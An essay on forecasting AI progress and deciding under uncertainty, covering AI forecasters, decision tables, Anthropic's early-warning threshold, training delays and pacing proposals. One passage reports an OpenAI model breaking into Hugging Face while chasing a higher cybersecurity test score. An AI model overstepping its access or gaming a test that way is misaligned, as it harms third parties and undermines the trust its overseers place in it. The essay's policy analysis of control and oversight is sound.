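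The clearest benefit of AI forecasters is speed. Astral Codex Ten asked one whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, it read 212 sources and answered 7%. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If forecasts became useful only up to ten weeks ahead, a human panel that took four weeks to answer would use up much of that time, while a bot could update its forecast every morning. Bots could also write and score thousands of short questions, which would help people notice a change in trend sooner.

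Speed doesn't provide a base rate, make an old question meaningful again, or provide feedback on the distant future. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster that learns from its own results. Every day it gets questions based on news from 125 websites. Most of its practice comes from events that resolve the next day, so it gets a great deal of feedback on short-term forecasts but none on forecasts for 2035. A second bot gave 8.8% for the question about colds, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement among all three forecasters is reassuring, but they may have relied on much the same articles, and nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

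Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten also asked two bots how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided the question was probably too unusual for the bots to judge well. He may be right, since their record comes mostly from elections, wars and company results. But people could use the same argument to reject any forecast they dislike, and the bots have no record on unusual questions that would show whether the argument is correct.

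Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The scores don't yet show whether they are right. A rise from −20 to about zero could mean that the bots are approaching a ceiling or that they are about to overtake people. Another year or two of results should help. Even if election forecasts have a ceiling, forecasts of AI research might have a different one, since a bot with access to a laboratory's experiments would have much more information than any outsider. Popper's limit on predicting one's own discoveries would still apply to it.

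A forecaster can be accurate without helping anyone understand the subject. Suppose a bot in 2031 gives an 85% chance that a new training method will double the speed of research within a month, and its forecasts of this kind have come true 85% of the time. Laboratories could rely on that number even if nobody on their staff could follow the reasons. Trend extrapolation, base rates and scoring would still work, but people would no longer make the forecasts they use.

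That arrangement is safe only for questions like those in the bot's track record. When the bot forecasts something that will happen only once, people need another reason to believe it, usually an explanation they can check. If its reasoning depends on ideas that no person understands, they won't have such an explanation either.

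## How can decisions be made when forecasts are weak?

An AI company can't put off every decision until it has a forecast it trusts. Take a laboratory that must choose this month whether to start training its next model. If AI research stays at its present pace, waiting only wastes money and holds up useful products. If research is about to accelerate sharply, the new model may be dangerous, and the laboratory will wish it had improved its security first. The table gives invented costs, which combine every kind of harm, including the benefits people lose through delay:

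| Choice | Cost if the pace stays the same | Cost if it accelerates sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | 0 | 100 |
| Wait six weeks and improve safeguards | 4 | 60 |
| Stop for a year | 50 | 20 |

The standard method is to weight each possible loss by its probability and choose the option with the lowest total. At a 20% chance of acceleration, the expected loss is 20 for training now, 15.2 for waiting and 44 for stopping, so the laboratory should wait. Training now is best only if the chance is below about 9%, and stopping only if it is above about 53%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 10% and 50% would therefore both choose to wait this month, even though their forecasts are far apart.

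Doubt about the probability doesn't change the choice here either. Someone who is sure the probability is 20% should choose the same as someone who thinks 5% and 35% are equally likely.

The method needs much more precise probabilities when the possible harm is extreme. If the harm from acceleration is 100 times as great, because it might include human extinction, training now is best only below a 0.1% chance, and stopping is best above about 1.1%. The decision then depends on telling very small probabilities apart, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about feelings dressed up as numbers is most convincing in this case.

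### Choosing without probabilities

Another method looks for a choice that does tolerably well in every scenario. One version compares choices by regret, which is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for that scenario. Training now has a regret of 0 if the pace stays the same and 80 if it accelerates. Waiting has regrets of 4 and 40, and stopping has 50 and 0. Waiting is the best choice by this measure because its largest regret, 40, is the smallest of the three. The comparison doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios.

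But somebody had to choose the scenarios. Suppose the laboratory adds one in which a careless rival takes the lead during any delay. In that scenario, waiting or stopping costs 110 and training now costs 20. The worst regrets become 80 for training now and 90 for the other two options, so the laboratory would choose to train now. It would make the same choice even if the chance of such a rival were one in a million. Deciding which scenarios are likely enough to include is a rough forecast, and it's easy to make one without noticing.

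Keeping options open is most valuable when the laboratory will learn something in time to act on it. Suppose waiting six weeks would reveal which of the two original scenarios is true. The laboratory could then train if there is no acceleration, for a total loss of 4, or stop for a year if there is, for a total loss of 24. With a 20% chance of acceleration, the average loss is 8, about half the loss from waiting without learning anything. Six weeks may be too short, though, as METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven.

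Keeping options open does not always favour delay. A laboratory that postpones a training run can start it later, but it may never regain its lead. Going ahead also carries a risk that can't be undone, because although the laboratory can halt the run halfway, it can't take back a stolen model.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

A laboratory can also decide in advance which observation will change its plans. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or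 some other input.

The company applied this rule in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they disagreed about the threshold and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

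METR published that review on 5 November. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded that it already had.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. The threshold compares today's pace with an earlier pace, while the August statement, as Benzinga reports it, compares today's pace with what it would be without AI. METR estimated in October that the first ratio was about 2 and the second about 1.7, so a company whose pace had doubled since the earlier period could truthfully deny that AI had doubled it. METR also used an average over nineteen months as the earlier pace, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained period. If the pace in that period was 20% above the average, METR's factor of 2 falls to 1.67.

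Even with an agreed baseline, measurement error would make a trigger unreliable. Suppose estimates of the pace, as a multiple of the old one, have a standard error of 0.5, which is smaller than METR's doubts suggest. If the true multiple is 2.3, a trigger set at 2 will miss it 27% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 1.5 cuts the misses to 5%, but it will then go off 34% of the time when the true multiple is only 1.3.

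So the burden of proof matters as much as the number. An uncertain estimate just below 2, like Anthropic's private one in August, would not trigger a rule that required proof of a doubling, but it would trigger one that applied unless progress was shown not to have doubled. The second kind of rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm causes some delay, while a missed doubling may leave no time to respond.

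The decision also still depends on forecasting, because the company can reach the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. Anthropic both writes the rule and takes the first measurement. It updated the threshold between its February and August reports. The change may well have been an improvement, since METR had objected in its review of the February report that the argument overlooked large accelerations before full automation, and the July definition covers those. METR had also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". That error matters because the survey was small and a safety conclusion partly rests on it.

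Some triggers, such as a break-in, need no such measurement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. But a trigger of this kind works only after something has gone wrong. Limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to rules based on capability, would be easier to check beforehand. That advantage is likely to grow, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from 20 November.

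### A delay of six weeks, or of two days

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had faced the choice in the table and decided to wait. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided they needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage about the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

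This decision needed very little forecasting of the kind the AI Futures Project does. Anthropic compared its existing safeguards with the standard it wanted and found a gap. The gap would have remained even if every forecaster had moved the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from 2027 to 2030. But Anthropic still had to expect that its next model would be dangerous enough, if stolen or badly aligned, to justify a higher standard. It also had to estimate how long the security work would take and what its competitors would do meanwhile. Engineers and managers routinely estimate how long work will take, and they find out within months whether they were right.

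The benefit of the delay is harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates it.

The figure is so low because Anthropic is postponing only one training run. Its staff and existing AI models will keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research, say, 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

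Both numbers can therefore be right. The security team gets six weeks to prepare for this particular model, while the world gets perhaps two or three extra days before AI becomes much more dangerous.

Amodei also announced an experiment that could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated what such waits would do if they applied to every improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

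| Waiting period | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because each new generation brings another one. It is well below the sum of the waits, though, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. With six generations and 14-day waits, the delay would total 84 days if all research stopped during each wait.

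These estimates all come from one family of models, and that family had given METR's November result less than a 4% chance. An error in the starting date would shift both timelines, with and without the wait, so the difference between them should be more reliable than either date. But an error in how much a new model helps research would change the difference itself.

### When a warning comes too late

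A warning helps only if people can respond before the change it warns of. Anthropic's threshold did badly by this standard. The August report described the models of 15 July, and METR's review came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date. If METR took as long to judge the models that existed on 5 November, its review would come out on 26 February 2027. SAR arrives at about that time in the median of the simulation runs that the AI Futures Project kept in November, although the forecasters' own dates were mostly later in 2027.

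Measuring is also only the start of a response. People then have to agree on what to do and do it. Suppose this takes nine months in all, and that progress becomes too fast to manage when the multiplier, measured against research without AI, reaches 5. Suppose too that the part of the multiplier above 1 doubles every D months. To leave R months for a response, the alarm has to go off at

trigger = 1 + 4 / 2^(R/D)

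With R at nine months, the trigger depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Multiplier at which the alarm must go off |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 1.2 |

Faster change requires an earlier warning, when the signal is harder to distinguish from measurement error. METR would not be surprised by results for Anthropic that correspond to multipliers from about 1.2 to 2.1, so its methods could barely support a warning triggered at 1.2. If each doubling took less time than the last, the warning would have to come even earlier.

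Preparing the response in advance helps more than a better measurement would. If people could respond in three months instead of nine, the trigger for a two-month doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.4. This is the best argument for the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed in July 2026. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They could hold that view without knowing when anyone would use the option. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* adds that companies and governments that skip the groundwork may be unable to coordinate later, or may have to do so by much worse means.

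Separate decisions by individual companies don't provide that option. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

Governments respond more slowly than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow to respond to AI. He notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law that took those four years to write would have been out of date by the time it passed.

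Competitors also limit the response. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone adopted a 60-day wait, the modelled delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

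### Slow down, prepare or carry on

People who agree that forecasts are weak still disagree about what to do. Complete ignorance would not support any side because, as Bostrom objected to Vinge, people who could anticipate nothing would have no reason to try to influence the outcome.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. Amodei's first essay on pacing sounded to him like a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

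Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres is therefore safe at 50 but not at 85. Häggström's driver can hardly see a hand held out in front, so no useful speed is safe. The dispute over whether to slow or stop is thus partly about how much warning to expect. Someone who expects clear signs of danger months in advance can favour slowing down without contradiction, but someone who expects none should want to stop, if stopping is possible.

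In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits. He had illustrated the second point in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A fair comparison of the harms of pausing and continuing has to count the people harmed by delay.

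An unsigned summary by the Improve the News Foundation presents two common arguments for carrying on until the evidence is firmer. The first is that a pause would increase danger because defenders need hands-on experience, and the second is that regulating what nobody has built yet is "backwards thinking". The first is fair, but a society that waits until the technology exists may have no time left to regulate it. Naam's figures support a better argument. He estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If he is right, a long pause would give up large benefits and prevent very little harm. But a loop can strengthen, so his argument supports carrying on only while someone keeps checking the loop's strength.

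In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead respond to uncertainty by recommending resilience, meaning that society should get better at absorbing harm whatever causes it. They regard AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a new species that might escape control, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker is a teenager or an AI system, so resilience requires almost no forecast. But it takes time to build, because hospitals replace their computers slowly.

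Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. That qualification is sensible, but it makes resilience depend on the same hard-to-measure event as everything else in this dispute.

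In September 2026 Narayanan said he didn't think the event was close, partly because Anthropic's own chart still showed no work at its highest automation level. Even if AI could do every task that people can specify, he expected people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He also warned that researchers' productivity is easy to see, whereas real scientific progress often becomes clear only in retrospect. If he's right, a trigger based on productivity could go off too soon, and one based on real progress could go off years late.

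Yet he thinks the remaining human bottleneck is essential for keeping control, and that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Amodei also considers a fully closed loop dangerous for any company to build. OpenAI, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, wrote that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". People with very different forecasts can support a ban on closing the loop, because the ban would restrict almost nothing if the loop is decades away. They would still have to agree on what counts as closed, because a laboratory could keep one employee who approves each new model without understanding any of the research behind it.
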